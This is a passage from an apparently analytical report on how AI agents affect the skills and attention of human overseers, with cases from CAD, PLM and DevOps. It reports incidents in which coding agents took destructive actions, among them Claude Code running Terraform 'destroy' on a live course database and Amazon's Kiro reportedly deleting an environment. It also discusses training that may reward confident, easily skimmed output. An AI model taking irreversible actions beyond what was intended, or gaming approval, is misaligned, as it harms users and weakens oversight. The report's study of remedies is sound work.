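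People can also learn strategies without years of practice. Bhavnani and John compared a seven-week computing course for first-year university students that taught only commands with a version that also taught strategies for using them. Preliminary results suggested that students in the second version learned strategies they could apply in several programs. They scored about the same on command exams as students taught only commands (95.5 against 96.1). The course covered word processing, spreadsheets and the UNIX operating system, not CAD.

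Woolman (2024) argues in *Engineering Design* that engineering students should still create their own designs in CAD, and that engineers should help check drawings to stay fluent in the conventions. This is a teacher's opinion, but it fits the idea that careful checking can be a form of practice.

### The Sleipner A platform

Engineers relied on complex software long before AI, and the loss of the Sleipner A gas platform shows that skilled people can check software's output and still miss an error. On 23 August 1991, builders were lowering the North Sea platform's 110-metre concrete base into a Norwegian fjord to fit the deck on top. A wall gave way, water came in faster than the pumps could remove it, and the base sank and imploded. Nobody died, but the loss came to about $700 million, according to *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000). Collins and Vecchio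 had analysed the failure for the engineering firm responsible for the design.

The base was a cluster of 24 large cells, with small triangular spaces between them that filled with water. The walls of these spaces had to withstand the pressure of 70 metres of water. With the usual safety margin, they should not have failed before 105 metres. They would have held until 120 metres according to the design code's formulas, but one failed at about 65 metres.

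Two calculations made the walls seem safer than they were. The first was a finite element analysis, in which software divides a structure into small pieces and calculates the forces on each. Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* puts the number of pieces at 23,000. Shear is the force that pushes one section of a wall past the next, and the analysis underestimated it at the ends of the walls. SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, put the underestimate at 47%. The second calculation overestimated how much shear the walls could bear. As a result, the designers left out the steel ties that would have reinforced the wall at that height. Statoil, the oil company that had ordered the platform, also blamed how the designers had arranged the other reinforcement.

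The engineers checked the software's work by hand, but they relied on the software to select the places to check. It examined several thousand places on the structure under several hundred loads and picked out the critical ones. Because of the two errors, it did not select the ends of these walls. Collins and colleagues note that an expensive and very formal quality assurance process also failed to catch the errors. They recommend that engineers always do simple hand calculations, both to check the computer and to understand the design better.

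A designer who asks a CAD assistant which dimensions need checking takes the same risk. If the AI has misunderstood what a hole is for, it may both put the hole in the wrong place and leave it off the list. Even a reviewer with excellent engineering knowledge would then miss the error if they checked only the listed dimensions.

Wackers (2004), in *Resonating Cultures*, argues that the design team made no fundamental error. He says that the rules left room for judgement, that the team exercised it sensibly, and that investigators saw mistakes because they already knew the outcome. The contractor had built eleven similar platforms without losing one, and the design had passed certified quality checks and outside reviews. If Wackers is right, the individual engineers deserve less blame, but the case for independent checks is no weaker, since the design passed every review.

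The accident is not evidence of deskilling, because the engineers could still design a platform without the software. Correcting the computer analysis would take a long time, and each day of lost gas production was worth perhaps $1 million, so they designed the replacement by hand. They used slide-rule-era methods that their predecessors had used on the first platforms of this type some 20 years earlier. By the time the new computer results were ready, the engineers had finished the design and builders had completed most of the platform.

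That recovery depended on older knowledge that the software had not yet displaced. A company whose engineers had only ever used the software would have had to wait for the corrected results. *Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident* (Holand, 1997) calls for a renewed emphasis on basic structural mechanics in teaching and for automatic warnings in commercial software.

### An incomplete list of assemblies

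The fault at Sleipner was in a place missing from the list of critical locations. PLM users could face the same difficulty in routine work. The company, parts and numbers in the following example are invented.

A pump maker finds that one of its bolts, part 4410, sometimes cracks, and decides to use a stronger bolt, part 4411. An engineer asks an AI agent to replace 4410 with 4411 in every assembly that uses it, starting on 1 March. The agent reports that four assemblies use the bolt and prepares the change for approval.

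| Assembly | Bolts in each | Built per year | Bolts per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump cover | 8 | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| Motor mount | 4 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Pump base | 4 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Valve block, revision C | 6 | 500 | 3,000 |

The engineer opens all four records. Each assembly does contain the old bolt, and the quantities, the new part number and the date are correct. The engineer approves the change.

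Three other items use the same bolt:

- Revision B of the valve block, which the company still builds for one customer. The agent searched only the latest revisions.
- A repair kit, which is in the spare-parts catalogue and not in any pump's bill of materials.
- A gearbox cover designed by a firm that the pump maker later bought. That firm's records call the identical bolt part 2187.

From 1 March, new pumps leave the factory with the stronger bolts in all four places. Two years later, a technician services one of them and installs weak bolts of the old type from a repair kit.

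Every item on the agent's list was correct, so checking those items, however carefully, would not have revealed that others were missing. The engineer needed a reason to suspect that the list was incomplete, which purchasing records could provide. The four assemblies on the list use 19,000 bolts a year, but the company buys 24,000 of part 4410. The other 5,000 go into 500 older valve blocks, which take six bolts each, and 200 repair kits, which take ten each.

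To make this comparison, the engineer has to realise that the number of bolts bought should roughly match the number used. Explaining the difference takes strategic knowledge of PLM, in particular knowing that a search covers only certain revisions and lists. Repeating the search with wider settings takes a little command knowledge or a more precise request to the agent.

The comparison still would not reveal the gearbox cover, because the company buys that bolt under its other number. To find it, someone has to know that the firm the company acquired had its own part numbers and that nobody merged the two sets. A general PLM course would not teach this history of one company. People tend to learn such things by handling changes themselves and dealing with the complaints when they miss something. An engineer who had only approved the agent's lists might not know there was anything to look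 for, like the accountants who did not realise they had to track the differences between two sets of figures.

An engineer searching by hand with the PLM system's default settings might also find four assemblies and stop there. But the engineer would see the search form, perhaps with a box marked "latest revisions only", and could notice the limit. An agent's report could include the same information. A more capable agent might also search old revisions, spare-parts lists and duplicate numbers without being asked, and do it more thoroughly than a busy person would. The engineer would then have fewer gaps to find and fewer chances to learn where they usually are.

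## Incidents and workers' own accounts in software operations

The pump maker example is hypothetical, but agents that operate infrastructure software have already caused real losses, and at least one engineer has described his in detail. Such an account can show how an overseer came to miss an error, which can't be learned from a count of reverted changes. In surveys and interviews, workers also describe what they notice about their own skills. Almost all of this evidence comes from software work, where mistakes usually take effect sooner than in CAD or PLM.

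### Terraform and its state file

On 26 February 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of DataTalks.Club, a community whose free courses in data and machine-learning engineering have drawn more than 100,000 sign-ups. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. The community's founder, Alexey Grigorev, published a post-mortem, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, in his newsletter, alexeyondata.

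Grigorev ran the course platform on Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing over the internet, and managed it with Terraform, a widely used DevOps tool. Terraform builds and changes a service to match its configuration files. It also keeps a state file that records the real resources it manages and matches each one to an entry in those files.

The engineer normally starts with the "plan" command, which lists what Terraform would create, change or delete. The "apply" command shows the list, waits for approval and then makes the changes. "Destroy" lists everything in the state file, waits for approval and then deletes it. An auto-approve option skips the approval step. Most of the oversight in this routine is reading the list before approving it.

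Terraform relies on the state file to track what it has already built. If the file is missing, Terraform plans to build everything again, even if the service is running normally.

### How the agent deleted the database

Grigorev was moving a second community's website to AWS with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent advised him to keep the new site separate from the course platform. He put both in the same Terraform setup so they could share a network, which would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

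Grigorev had recently changed computers. He assumed the state file was in online storage, but it was still on the old machine, so Terraform on the new one had no record of the course platform. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he said that the agent's plan listed about a hundred new resources when he expected five or six. He realised something was wrong, but the agent was already creating the resources because he had it in a mode that skips requests for permission. He stopped it and found that the state file was missing.

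Grigorev then asked the agent to remove the duplicates it had created. He says he told it to leave the live platform alone and to show him a list first. While it worked, he copied his Terraform folder from the old computer, including the real state file, and pointed the agent to the archive so it could compare the two sets of resources. The agent unpacked the archive into its working folder, which replaced the current state file with the one for the live platform, and he didn't notice.

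The agent had been deleting duplicates one by one, but then proposed running "destroy" instead, on the grounds that Terraform had created them and could remove them more cleanly. Grigorev thought this made sense and let it go ahead.

| Stage | What the state file listed | What "destroy" would delete |
|---|---|---|
| New computer, before the first run | Nothing | Nothing |
| After the interrupted first run | The duplicates | The duplicates |
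| After the agent unpacked the archive | The live course platform | The live course platform |

The command was the same in every row. Grigorev's reason for approving it was correct for the second row, but the third row applied by the time the agent ran it.

The database, servers and network disappeared, and AWS deleted the automatic backups along with the database. One table in the database had 1,943,200 rows of course answers. Grigorev upgraded to a support plan that added about 10% to his bill. AWS staff found a copy that he could not see from his account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

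### An expert who lost track

Grigorev teaches Terraform, and there is little sign that he had lost the skill to use it. He saw at once that a hundred new resources made no sense, whereas a newcomer might have let the first run finish. He told Rootly that, working by hand, he would not have unpacked his live state file into the working folder and then run "destroy", because he knows exactly what that does. Nobody tested him without the agent, and such claims are easy to make in hindsight, but avoiding that mistake is basic knowledge for anyone who teaches the tool.

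Grigorev's disengagement explains more of what happened. He wrote on alexeyondata that he had treated planning, applying and destroying as things he could delegate, which "removed the last safety layer". The list of deletions would have included the live database, and he would have understood the list if he had read it.

However, he was still paying some attention. He interrupted the first run, asked why it had gone wrong and gave the agent sensible instructions. At the end he lacked one fact, that the state file had changed, and he would have known it if he had unpacked the archive himself. He would not have learned which state file was in the folder from a refresher course in Terraform. Similarly, most of Casner's pilots could still work the radio equipment but lost track of a flight that the computer had been following for them.

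His expertise may even have made things worse. He overruled the agent's advice to keep the two sites separate, and he told Rootly that he is probably still overconfident in his Terraform skills.

He also had a gap in his knowledge unrelated to delegation. He hadn't known that deleting this kind of database also deletes its automatic backups, and he had never fully tested restoring one. People seldom practise recovery, with or without AI, so even someone expert in a tool's daily use can be inexperienced at recovery.

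After the loss, Grigorev stopped letting agents run Terraform commands. The agent now prepares a plan, and he reads it and runs the commands himself. This protects the database and gives him back some of the practice he had handed over.

### The Kiro outage at Amazon

Outsiders know much less about an outage at AWS itself in December 2025. The Financial Times, citing four unnamed people, reported in February 2026 that a system had gone down for 13 hours after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, the agent decided it needed to "delete and recreate the environment". Tom's Hardware's *AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims* quotes a senior AWS employee who said there had been at least two outages in which engineers "let the AI resolve an issue without intervention".

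Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. In press statements reproduced by Engadget, it added that Kiro requests authorisation by default, but that the employee involved had broader permissions than expected. It called the report of a second AWS outage entirely false. Its new safeguards include mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

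Both accounts of the December outage could be true. An employee may have had too much access, and an agent using that access may have deleted something it shouldn't have. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* reports that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied the deletion. Amazon says the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. That is a good argument for limiting access, but a person doing the job by hand might not have chosen to delete the environment.

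Neither account describes what the engineers knew. If they let the agent work without intervention, they may have been able to spot a bad plan but never looked at the agent's plan. AWS wrote an internal report on the outage but never made it public, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. The new peer review requirement suggests that Amazon wanted a second person to check such changes, which would be sensible even if no one had lost any skill.

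A similar dispute followed in March 2026, after several failures of Amazon's shopping site. Ars Technica (2026), in *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes*, carries a Financial Times report that an internal briefing note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a "trend of incidents". Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, cites a CNBC report that the reference to AI was no longer in the document by the time of the meeting. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools. It attributed that incident to an engineering team's error and said its systems had allowed the error to have too broad an effect.

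Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, links the site's failures to "inaccurate advice" that an AI agent took from an old wiki. To catch that kind of mistake, an engineer has to know that the wiki is out of date. General programming skill would not provide that knowledge, just as a PLM course would not teach the pump maker's engineer the acquired firm's part numbers.

An unnamed Amazon engineer told Nolan that people rely on AI so much that "they stop reviewing the code altogether". This describes disengagement, but it is one person's impression of a very large company.

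### Automation in earlier software incidents

Software companies relied on automation long before they had AI agents. *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software* (Nash, 2024) analyses incidents from the VOID, a public collection of more than 10,000 software incident reports that Nash heads. She searched it for terms such as "automation", "load balancer" (a program that spreads traffic across servers) and "self-healing". She found 459 reports, of which 189 remained after a first round of classification.

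People had to intervene to resolve 75% of the incidents that involved automation. In some incidents the automation detected the problem or helped to fix it, while in others it contributed to the failure or hindered the repair.

Nash takes this as support for Bainbridge's argument that automated systems still depend on people. The figure suggests that companies still need people who can recover a service. But it doesn't show whether those people are getting worse at this, since Nash did not measure skill or give a trend over time in the talk.

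The 75% figure also overstates how often automation needs human help, because faults that it handles alone often go unreported. When a load balancer steers traffic around a broken server, for example, customers notice nothing and nobody writes a report. In an invented example, automation deals with 1,000 faults and people have to step in for 15 of them. If the company writes up only 20 of the faults, including those 15, people will have intervened in 75% of the reports but only 1.5% of the faults. Any collection of incident reports has this bias.

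News about AI agents is also skewed towards failures, because an engineer who finds and corrects a mistake in an agent's plan has no disaster to write about. People deleted live databases by hand before there were agents, so we can't infer from a growing number of AI stories whether delegation has made such losses more common. To find out, researchers would need to count serious errors per thousand changes, with and without agents. To show that fading skill was to blame, they would also have to compare engineers who had kept practising with engineers who had not. He and colleagues' revert records at least include the changes that went well, and the share of changes reverted in those records did not rise.

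Grigorev's loss is one incident, but it shows that knowing a tool well does not always protect the person overseeing an agent.

### Anthropic's staff on the "paradox of supervision"

When people slowly stop acquiring knowledge, the loss may not cause a visible failure for years, so incidents are weak evidence of it. Workers may notice the loss earlier. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. On average, they said they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year before. More than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work.

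The company also examined 200,000 records of its staff using Claude Code. Between February and August 2025, the agent's longest run of actions without human input rose from an average of about 10 per session to 21, while the average number of human messages fell from 6.2 to 4.1. Staff stepped in less often even though their tasks had become somewhat harder. They may have been less careful, or the agent may have needed less correction.

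Anthropic describes a "paradox of supervision" in which using Claude well requires supervising it, but supervising it requires coding skills that may fade if people use it too much. One employee worried more about finding it harder to use AI safely on important work than about losing the skills for their own sake.

Some employees said they were learning less than they used to. One used to explore every configuration option of a new tool, but now asked the AI how to use it and felt they lacked expertise as a result. Another said that debugging a hard problem used to involve reading documentation and code that turned out to be irrelevant but helped them understand how the system worked, whereas Claude went straight to the problem. Both employees were describing never-skilling, though they already had professional skills. The first account is particularly relevant to CAD, where exploring menus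 is one way to discover that a program can relate a hole to an edge.

Other employees disagreed. One said that testing ideas quickly with AI had sped up their learning. Another was sure that their skills were fading, but thought they no longer needed them and could regain them if necessary. A third had lost only less important skills, such as making charts, and could still write critical code very well.

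Being able to regain a skill is enough only if workers can do so before the job requires it. The accountants Rinta-Kahila studied took about two years to clearly improve their skills, which is far too long for an engineer facing a failed service.

The interviews also offer some support for the idea that oversight takes expertise. A security engineer recalled that Claude once proposed a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", like something a very talented junior engineer might propose. It took experience to see the problem. But the engineer could describe only the errors they caught and had no way to count the ones they missed.

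Anthropic does not report how many of its staff felt their skills were fading, so we can't tell whether this was common. About half the survey responses came from people who answered posts on internal message channels, and the rest came from 64 of the 207 people the researchers contacted directly. The researchers interviewed the first 53 people to respond. People with strong opinions in either direction may have been more likely to take part. The answers were not anonymous, and Anthropic sells the product, which may have discouraged complaints. The researchers did not test how well staff worked without AI.

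### Confidence in checking AI answers

*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* surveyed students and staff at a German university three times over six months about whether they felt able to check an AI's work. The survey asked about problems in general and included four mathematical exercises.

| Share who felt able to | First wave | Second wave | Third wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve a difficult problem alone | 90% | 86% | 73% |
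| Check the answer to a difficult problem | 86% | 91% | 68% |
| Check the answer to a complex problem | 65% | 73% | 59% |

The apparent decline from 86% to 68% could easily be due to chance. Only 21 people took part in the first wave, 36 in the second and 23 in the third, and the percentages correspond to 18 people out of 21 and then 15 out of 22. Some people also left between waves and others joined, and the share of students rose from 43% to 61%. There was no comparison group that went without AI.

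Even a real fall in confidence would not necessarily mean a fall in skill. In the third wave, 48% of answers to the hardest exercise, a profit-maximisation problem, were correct, but more than 80% of those who rated ChatGPT's solution to it believed it was right. These people were overconfident, so becoming less sure would have made their confidence more accurate.

### Work beyond a developer's own skill

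Many developers say that AI lets them do more. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues (2026) asked Microsoft developers in August 2026 whether AI had let them do anything at work that they couldn't do before. Of the 331 whose answers they analysed, 45% described doing familiar work faster, 36.9% described work that had been out of reach, and 12.4% described new kinds of work, such as directing agents.

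Some of the second group had lacked only time, but 24.2% of all respondents were doing work beyond their own skill, knowledge or capacity. One respondent said they could now set up deployment pipelines, the automated steps that move new code into a live service, "which I did not have the skills to do before".

This developer has not lost any skill and may be gaining some. But they are now responsible for infrastructure they have never operated unaided, which is a riskier position than Grigorev's. A study that measured only declining skill would miss this case. To judge whether oversight has become worse, we would also need to know who did this work before. Checking may now be weaker if a specialist did it, but if nobody did, there was no earlier oversight to weaken.

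Another respondent relied on knowledge of their field to catch things the AI made up, and feared missing more of them as that knowledge went out of date. Choudhuri and colleagues call a developer who keeps approving work they can no longer follow a "hollow orchestrator". They cite research by Ehsan and colleagues on clinicians who spent a year using an AI to plan treatments. Early gains in efficiency hid a gradual decline in the clinicians' judgement, which Ehsan's team called "intuition rust". The Microsoft survey did not test whether any respondents had reached this point.

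The researchers asked only about gains, so the answers don't show whether losses were rarer or smaller. They invited 4,000 developers, and 355 (8.9%) replied. Of those analysed, 89% said AI helped them "a lot" or "quite a bit", but less enthusiastic developers may not have replied. People can also misjudge whether their own work has got better or worse. Choudhuri and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Becker and colleagues in which developers working on their own projects took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them faster.

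### What developers say and what they do

People who distrust AI do not always check its work. TechTarget reports on a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells code-checking software. Although 96% did not trust AI-written code to work correctly, only 48% always checked it before adding it to a project. So at least 48% distrusted the code but sometimes left it unchecked.

Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026) found one possible reason in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, a study of developers in Bangladesh. AI companies often charge by the amount of text a model reads and writes. One developer accepted code he had doubts about because discarding it would waste what he had already paid, and he planned to fix any bugs later.

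Latif and colleagues surveyed 116 people, most of them professional developers, and 28.4% felt their skills were eroding. Nearly all (99.1%) had at some point accepted AI-written code that turned out to have a subtle bug. The second figure means little without a comparison, since most programmers have at some point accepted a colleague's code with a subtle bug in it.

The answers about reading are more useful. Only 25% of respondents said they thoroughly read every line of AI-written code before running it. Based on the study's percentages, they included 21 of the 41 people with at least eight years' experience, but only 8 of the 72 with less. Experience may teach people to read carefully, or careful people may stay in the profession longer. Experienced developers may also be more inclined to say they read everything.

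To supplement self-reports, the researchers watched 14 developers build a small web application with their usual AI tools. Partway through, they asked each developer to explain, fix or change a specific part of it. Three who had written the critical code themselves went straight to the right file. Two others had typed hardly any of their code but were just as quick, because their teams had given the agent written conventions that the developers already knew. Another three could not find the code.

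Latif and colleagues conclude that understanding depended on whether people had written the code, deliberately read it or knew its conventions, not on seniority. But all three people who could not find the code were juniors, and 14 people are too few to separate the effect of experience from the effect of how they worked. One of the three had stopped the agent during the session because he saw its reasoning going wrong, but afterwards he could not locate a small bug in the finished program.

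## Ways to keep oversight competent

Employers who want competent overseers first need to know why overseers miss errors. Training does little for a skilled reviewer who has no time to read, and blocking an agent from deleting a database doesn't improve anyone's understanding of databases. Researchers have tested only a few remedies, and none of the tests below measured whether the remedy helped CAD or PLM users catch more errors.

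| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistants that explain or give hints | Never-skilling | A school trial of a guided tutor | Slower work |
| Tasks reserved for juniors | Never-skilling | A proposal | Slower work and more checking by seniors |
| Scheduled work without AI | Deskilling | Indirect, from studies of forgetting and retraining | Working hours |
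| Deliberate friction, rotation and planted errors | Disengagement | Mostly proposals, with some indirect support | Delay, irritation and surveillance |
| Automated checks | Dependence on the overseer's skill | A test of a geometry validator on AI-written parts | Writing and maintaining the checks |

### Assistants that leave work to the learner

An assistant can protect learning by leaving the instructive part of a task to the user. Anthropic describes the Learning and Explanatory modes of its own Claude Code, and the Study Mode of OpenAI's ChatGPT, as designed to foster understanding, but it reports no test of them. In CAD, such a mode might build a bracket except for the position of its hole, then ask the designer which edge the hole should follow.

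The closest evidence comes from the guided tutor in the Turkish school trial, which prevented harm but did not improve learning. Teachers had designed its hints for that course. Nobody can design hints in advance for every part a company will need, so a commercial learning mode has to produce its own, which may be worse. The researchers also decided which tutor each student used, whereas an employee with a deadline can switch a learning mode off.

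Learning modes take longer, though perhaps not by much. In Shen and Tamkin's study, programmers who asked only conceptual questions took just a few minutes longer than those who delegated everything, but they chose how to use the AI themselves. The difference would probably be larger with an agent that can build a part in seconds.

Making help more expensive has less support, since it made no significant difference to how accurately Wu and colleagues' puzzle-solvers later worked alone.

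### Work reserved for juniors

A company can also keep some work away from the AI so that juniors can learn by doing it. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) propose building this into the software that divides work between people and agents. The software would track what each junior can do and assign tasks slightly beyond that level. The AI could supply a template or partly finished work, and give less help as the junior improved. Tomašev and colleagues prefer this to having juniors watch an agent work.

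Which tasks a junior does matters as much as how many. A junior who is given only fillets to add practises entering commands. To practise strategic knowledge, the junior could instead decide what each dimension of a bracket refers to and let the AI enter the commands.

Tomašev and colleagues also suggest giving people some tasks purely to maintain their skills, and call the result "minor inefficiencies". These might not stay minor. In an invented example, a company designs 100 brackets a month, and an engineer needs 10 minutes to request each one from an AI and review it, or about 17 hours in total. A junior working mostly by hand needs two hours per bracket, and a senior needs another half an hour to check it. Giving juniors ten of the brackets raises the total to 40 hours. The faster the AI gets, the less efficient this practice looks by comparison. The company also pays for all of the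 training, although the engineer may leave for a competitor.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes giving people back some of the practice they lose to AI, but does not test the idea. Beane's study of robotic surgery supports it indirectly, since trainees learned less well once the senior surgeon could do the whole operation alone. The study shows that removing practice does harm, but not how much practice a company would have to restore. Having a reason to practise may also matter. Contests that prohibit AI give programmers one, and an employer could do the same by requiring staff to pass a test without AI before they can approve designs.

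### Practice and tests without AI

People who already have a skill can keep it by using it. Airlines, for example, regularly bring pilots back to a simulator to practise and be tested. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, proposes that people who oversee agents should also practise regularly, by doing the underlying task without AI, so that the organisation always has someone who understands it.

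The pilot studies suggest that designers should practise keeping track of a model more than finding commands. A useful exercise would be to open an unfamiliar model, predict what will move when one dimension changes, and then change that dimension.

The exercises also need to vary, since practice with instrument failures did not seem to help the pilots in Casner's study handle unfamiliar ones. A company that uses the same faulty bracket in its exercise every year will teach staff to recognise that bracket, but not necessarily to spot other faults.

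Studies of forgetting give only a rough idea of how often to practise. Trainee pilots were worse at procedures after four months without flying, while some other procedural skills lasted at least a year. A session every three months therefore seems a reasonable starting point for skills that people no longer use at all. Four half-day sessions a year would take less than 1% of a full-time designer's hours.

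Rebuilding a lost skill could take much more work than maintaining it. The accountants who lost their software needed about two years of training and daily practice before they clearly improved, although some of them had never fully learned the task. A proper test would schedule work without AI for some engineers but not others, then compare how many planted faults each group caught a year later.

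Teams need to practice recovery separately, as Grigorev found with his backups. A DevOps team can rehearse restoring a database on a copy of the live system. A PLM team could pick a released change and measure how long it takes to find every supplier who received the old drawing.

Periodic unaided tests can then show whether the practice is working. Companies should hold the first test before introducing the AI, so that they have a baseline, which Casner and colleagues lacked.

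### Why attention fails

Practice will not help a reviewer who could find the fault but doesn't look. Mitchell and colleagues argue that working with agents makes this likely. People who use an agent have to pursue their own goal while also approving the agent's actions, judging whether they are safe and foreseeing their consequences. The agent produces plans, reasoning and commands faster than anyone can read them. After many routine approvals, people decide quickly and by habit, and they don't easily switch to careful analysis when a request needs it. Mitchell and colleagues add that people also do less of the underlying work, so they become less able to judge it.

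Mitchell and colleagues add that the problem could reinforce itself. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that an agent did well, and may train later versions on it. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Users of those later versions would then check even less. They describe this loop as a possibility and do not measure it.

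The claim about attention is better supported than the claim about skill. Grigorev's loss and Dissanayake and colleagues' interviews both fit the claim about attention, but the senior patent lawyers reviewed better after three months with AI, which doesn't fit the claim about skill. Whether oversight weakens or builds people's skills may depend on whether they only approve the AI's work or also read and correct it.

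### Friction, rotation and planted errors

Mitchell and colleagues' first proposal is deliberate friction, or making people think before they approve. The software might prompt them to record their own view before they see the AI's, or to state the assumption behind their approval. It might also offer several options instead of one to accept or reject. For example, a designer could write down how the bracket's hole should behave at other widths before seeing the finished bracket.

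Tufano and colleagues' code-review experiment gives some indirect support for recording one's own view before seeing the AI's. Developers reported half of the planted faults with or without ChatGPT's review, which listed 42%. If developers and ChatGPT had missed faults independently, together they would have found about 71%. Part of the shortfall may be because they found many of the same faults, and no group reviewed the code before seeing ChatGPT's list, so the size of any benefit is unknown.

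The second proposal is to support situation awareness, which means knowing what the agent has done and what state it has left things in. An agent could finish a logical unit of work and then summarize all its changes, so that the reviewer can judge related actions together. Such a summary might have helped Grigorev if it had included the replaced state file, though it would also have given him more to read.

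Third, employers could rotate people between tasks, or between doing the same task with and without AI, and split long periods of oversight into shifts. This would give people rest and some practice without AI. But a reviewer who takes over halfway has to work out what the agent has been doing, as the operators Bainbridge described did before their shifts, and the company would have to pay for that time.

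Too much friction defeats its purpose. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who are constantly asked for confirmation become desensitised and approve by default. They recommend letting routine work proceed and requiring a justification only when the stakes or the uncertainty are high. The software then needs a reliable way to identify those cases. An agent's own judgement is a poor guide. Grigorev's agent, for example, proposed "destroy" as the cleaner option. Whether an action can be undone is easier to establish in advance.

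Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence that users may dislike systems that add friction to reduce their overreliance on AI. They want employers to drop targets that reward volume, and to keep people from overseeing work they would benefit from approving. A company that has told its engineers to double their output would have to drop that target and accept less output.

Employers could plant known errors in an agent's work and see whether reviewers catch them. They could give a reviewer who misses an error a break, a different task or retraining. Combined with unaided tests, planted errors could also help employers tell whether a reviewer is disengaged or lacks skill.

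Measuring one person this way takes many planted faults. By the standard formulas, a reviewer who catches 10 of 20 could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 30% to 70%. To have an 80% chance of noticing that a reviewer's detection rate had fallen from 80% to 60%, an employer would need about 80 faults before the fall and another 80 after. Pooling the results of a whole team is more practical. Someone also has to remove every planted fault before it can affect the factory or the live service.

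Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge staff. They also suggest tracking whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same. Reviewers who know about this measure can inflate their recorded times by leaving a window open on their screen.

### Three objections to the case for supporting overseers

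Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that the effects are modest and people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine, they argue, returns something for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise, often while a longer plan is already running. They also cite users' own reports of fading attention and a study that recorded brain activity in people writing essays with AI. The difference between searching and authorising is real, but neither the reports nor the study shows that engineers can't learn to oversee agents well.

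Others expect better explanations and logs to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but reply that explanations help only if people read them critically, and that a fluent explanation can increase misplaced trust. No interface can fix exhaustion or a reviewer's lack of relevant expertise. The experiment on faulty database queries supports their caution, since none of the aids it tested significantly improved accuracy.

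The third objection is that oversight will become unnecessary once AI reliably does what people want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this depends on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that training on users' approvals is a poor way to build such an AI if those users have stopped checking. Even an AI that tries to do exactly what the designer wants may not know what the bracket will be bolted to. It could ask the designer, who would still need to know the answer.

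### Checks that run without the overseer's skill

Automated checks can catch some errors however little the overseer knows. The simplest block dangerous actions. A rule that blocks deletion of live databases would have protected Grigorev's course platform even though he had lost track of the state file. The agent must not be able to change the rule, which is why Tomašev and colleagues recommend giving agents only the permissions a task requires. Amazon's new peer review requirement adds a second person, which is slower and still relies on human skill. But a blocking rule covers only dangers that someone has foreseen, and it will sometimes stop a deletion that an engineer wants.

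Geometry validators check whether a CAD model can be built. In *CAD-Judge* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2025), an AI wrote construction steps for parts, and software tried to build each part from them. If the build failed, for example because an outline did not close, the AI received the error message and tried again.

| Retries allowed | Parts that failed to build | Average distance from the intended shape |
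|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.62% | 53.11 |
| 1 | 1.54% | 52.55 |
| 2 | 1.45% | 51.71 |
| 3 | 1.38% | 51.72 |

The distance compares points on the surfaces of the AI's part and the correct one, and a perfect match scores 0. Three retries cut the share of failed parts by almost half but reduced the average distance by less than 3%. With one retry, the median distance was 0.62, so most parts were very close to the intended shape and a minority were far from it. The validator had also passed the parts that were far off, because it could not check them against what the user wanted.

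Training an AI to pass a check can also distort its work. Zhou and colleagues rewarded their AI for matching the correct shapes, and it did slightly worse than a rival system at drawing arcs. They suspect the AI learned to use straight lines and circles instead because complex arcs had become too risky.

Automated tests can check how a model behaves as well as whether it builds. For the bracket, a test could set the width to 95, 120 and 150 mm and confirm each time that the hole is still 10 mm from the right edge. In the pump maker's case, software could run a nightly comparison of the bolts bought with the bolts used, so the engineer approving a change would not have to think of doing it. Like the comparison by hand, this check would miss the gearbox cover.

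A second AI can review work that nobody has written a test for. The software company that He and colleagues studied came to use automated review on most of its changes, and the share of changes it reverted did not rise. However, the study was not designed to measure how many errors the automated reviewers caught. Two AIs may also make the same mistake, especially if they share an underlying model. Tomašev and colleagues warn that depending on a few models creates a single point of failure.

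None of these checks can reliably catch a wrong specification. Suppose the hole has to meet a bolt on a machine frame, 90 mm from the bracket's left edge, but the designer mistakenly asks for it to stay 10 mm from the right edge. The AI does as asked, and the model passes the validator because it builds. It also passes the test written from the request. That test would reject the version with the distance fixed at 90 mm, which is correct here. A second AI that sees only the request and the model has no basis for flagging the error. Only a person or system with information about the frame can detect it.

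Automated checks therefore mean that fewer people need a skill, but some still do, and somebody has to update the checks when products change. The checks also take time and computing power. Tomašev and colleagues expect competition on speed and price to tempt agent providers to skip them, and want mandatory minimum checks for high-stakes tasks. People may also be overconfident about work that passes, as the participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study were.

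### What the EU AI Act requires

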